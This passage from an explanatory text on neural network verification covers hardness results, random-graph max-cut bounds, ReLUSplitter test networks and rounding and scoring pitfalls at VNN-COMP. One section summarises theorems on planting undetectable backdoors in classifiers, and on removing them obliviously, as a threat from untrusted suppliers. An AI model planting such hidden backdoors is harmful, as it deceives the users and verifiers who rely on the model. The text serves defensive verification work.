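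So hardness does not depend on exact coincidences between weights. But noise of 0.0005 leaves the structure of the formula intact, and training may never produce such a structure. Soltanalian notes that his theorem is about the worst starting network and does not predict how long a verifier will take on trained ones. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods for networks with helpful features, such as few inputs or few undecided units.

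### Average-case results for random graphs

A theorem about typical networks would need a precise description of the networks that training produces, which no one has. The closest results on average difficulty concern the maximum cut of random graphs.

A certification algorithm outputs an upper limit on the fraction of a graph's edges that any cut can contain, and the limit must be correct for every graph. One can ask how low a limit a fast algorithm can output for nearly all large random graphs in which every vertex has d edges. For the corresponding cut networks, this is the same as asking for the best output bound that can be proved quickly.

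A classic method uses the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table that records which vertices are joined). In nearly all large random graphs of this kind, every eigenvalue except the largest is at most about 2√(d − 1) in size. It follows that no cut contains more than a fraction

½ + √(d − 1)/d

of the edges, which is 97.1% for d = 3 and 93.3% for d = 4.

To see how much better an algorithm could do, Kunisky and Yu (2024) looked at Ramanujan graphs, which satisfy the same eigenvalue limit exactly. If one of them has a large cut, the limit alone can't rule out a cut of that size in a random graph. They conjectured that no other fast method can either. They found Ramanujan graphs with cuts containing 94.4% of the edges for d = 3 and 87.5% for d = 4.

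*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) narrowed the range from both sides. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, found a Ramanujan graph with d = 4 and a cut containing 91.1% of its edges. For d = 3, it found no graph better than Kunisky and Yu's. The new upper limits come from a mathematical argument that also uses powers of the adjacency matrix, which describe a wider neighborhood of each vertex.

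| Edges per vertex | Fast algorithms can certify | Previous limit | They cannot go below, if the conjecture holds | Previous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 87.5% |

For a random graph with four edges per vertex and 100,000 edges, a fast algorithm can prove that the cut network's output on the unit box never exceeds about 91,600. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can prove a limit much below 91,100, even though the true maximum is lower. Hardness is therefore not confined to a few unusual graphs. But these results are about random graphs, and they don't directly show how hard it is to verify a trained network such as an image classifier.

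### Who supplies the network

Even if training rarely produces hard networks, a hostile supplier can build them deliberately, without using cryptography. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program ReLUSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. They use it to generate test problems, and VNN-COMP 2026 included some of them. The two leading verifiers solved all 120 problems in that set, while SuperSimple solved 52.

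Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a much stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor lets someone who knows a secret key change the network's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The paper has two main theorems:

- If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test that only queries it can find an input where it differs from the original.
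- For a particular training method, random Fourier features, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. This assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to the lattice problems used in cryptography, is hard.

The paper also gives a version of the second theorem for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

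Suppose a clean network is robust at some input and its backdoored version is not. A fast exact verifier would distinguish the two, which the second theorem rules out. A correct verifier would never certify the backdoored network as robust at that input, but it might run out of time on both networks.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, the user can query the network at several random points and combine the results, so the network never receives the attacker's altered input. This works only when the task has suitable mathematical structure.

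A finished proof is equally valid whoever trained the network, but how to treat a timeout depends on the network's source. If the source is trusted, other evidence, such as random testing, may be enough to make up for the missing proof. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the timeout as a failure or require the supplier to provide a proof. That proof could be a list of the closed cases from branch and bound, with a bound for each, though the list can be extremely long.

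### Timeouts, loose bounds and rounding errors

When a verifier times out, the log is often enough to tell whether more time would help. If the number of open cases keeps growing and the highest remaining bound hardly moves, doubling the time limit probably won't be enough. Shrinking the input region, tightening the relaxation or retraining the network is more likely to work.

Programs that don't search usually fail by quickly returning "unknown". The gap between the highest output found and the upper bound is then useful to know. If the required limit is just below the upper bound, a little splitting may settle the question, but if it is just above the highest output found, a more thorough search for counterexamples is worth trying first.

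The most dangerous failure is a wrong "verified". One cause is rounding. The network

max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

returns x for every x between 0 and 1 in exact arithmetic. Standard 32-bit numbers can't represent 16,777,217, so a computer that uses them rounds the sum down and returns 0 for all these inputs. A verifier with the same rounding could "prove" that the output never exceeds 0.5. The remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In this example that gives an upper bound of 2, which is loose but correct. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but do not claim this for graphics processors.

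Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, the organizers of VNN-COMP found that the same input could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly on their own machines, and then also accepting those that came within a millionth of doing so. Kaulen and colleagues list the number of wrong answers under each rule:

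| Program | Exact rule | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, so its "verified" answers are not proofs. For the other programs, the difference means that some proofs held by such a small margin that rounding could decide the answer. The 2026 rules no longer let a near miss overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the official software rounds.

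Errors can also go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. In 2026, the program ACT finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No program found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the problem set's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. The scores therefore can't show whether ACT was unusually good at these problems or whether some of its proofs were wrong.

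A better test uses problems with known answers, such as the encoded 3-SAT formulas or SoundnessBench, a set of networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on SoundnessBench in 2026, its only one in the main track. Before relying on a "verified" result, an engineer can run the verifier on a few such problems, check that the property holds by more than the likely rounding error, and repeat the proof with an independent program.
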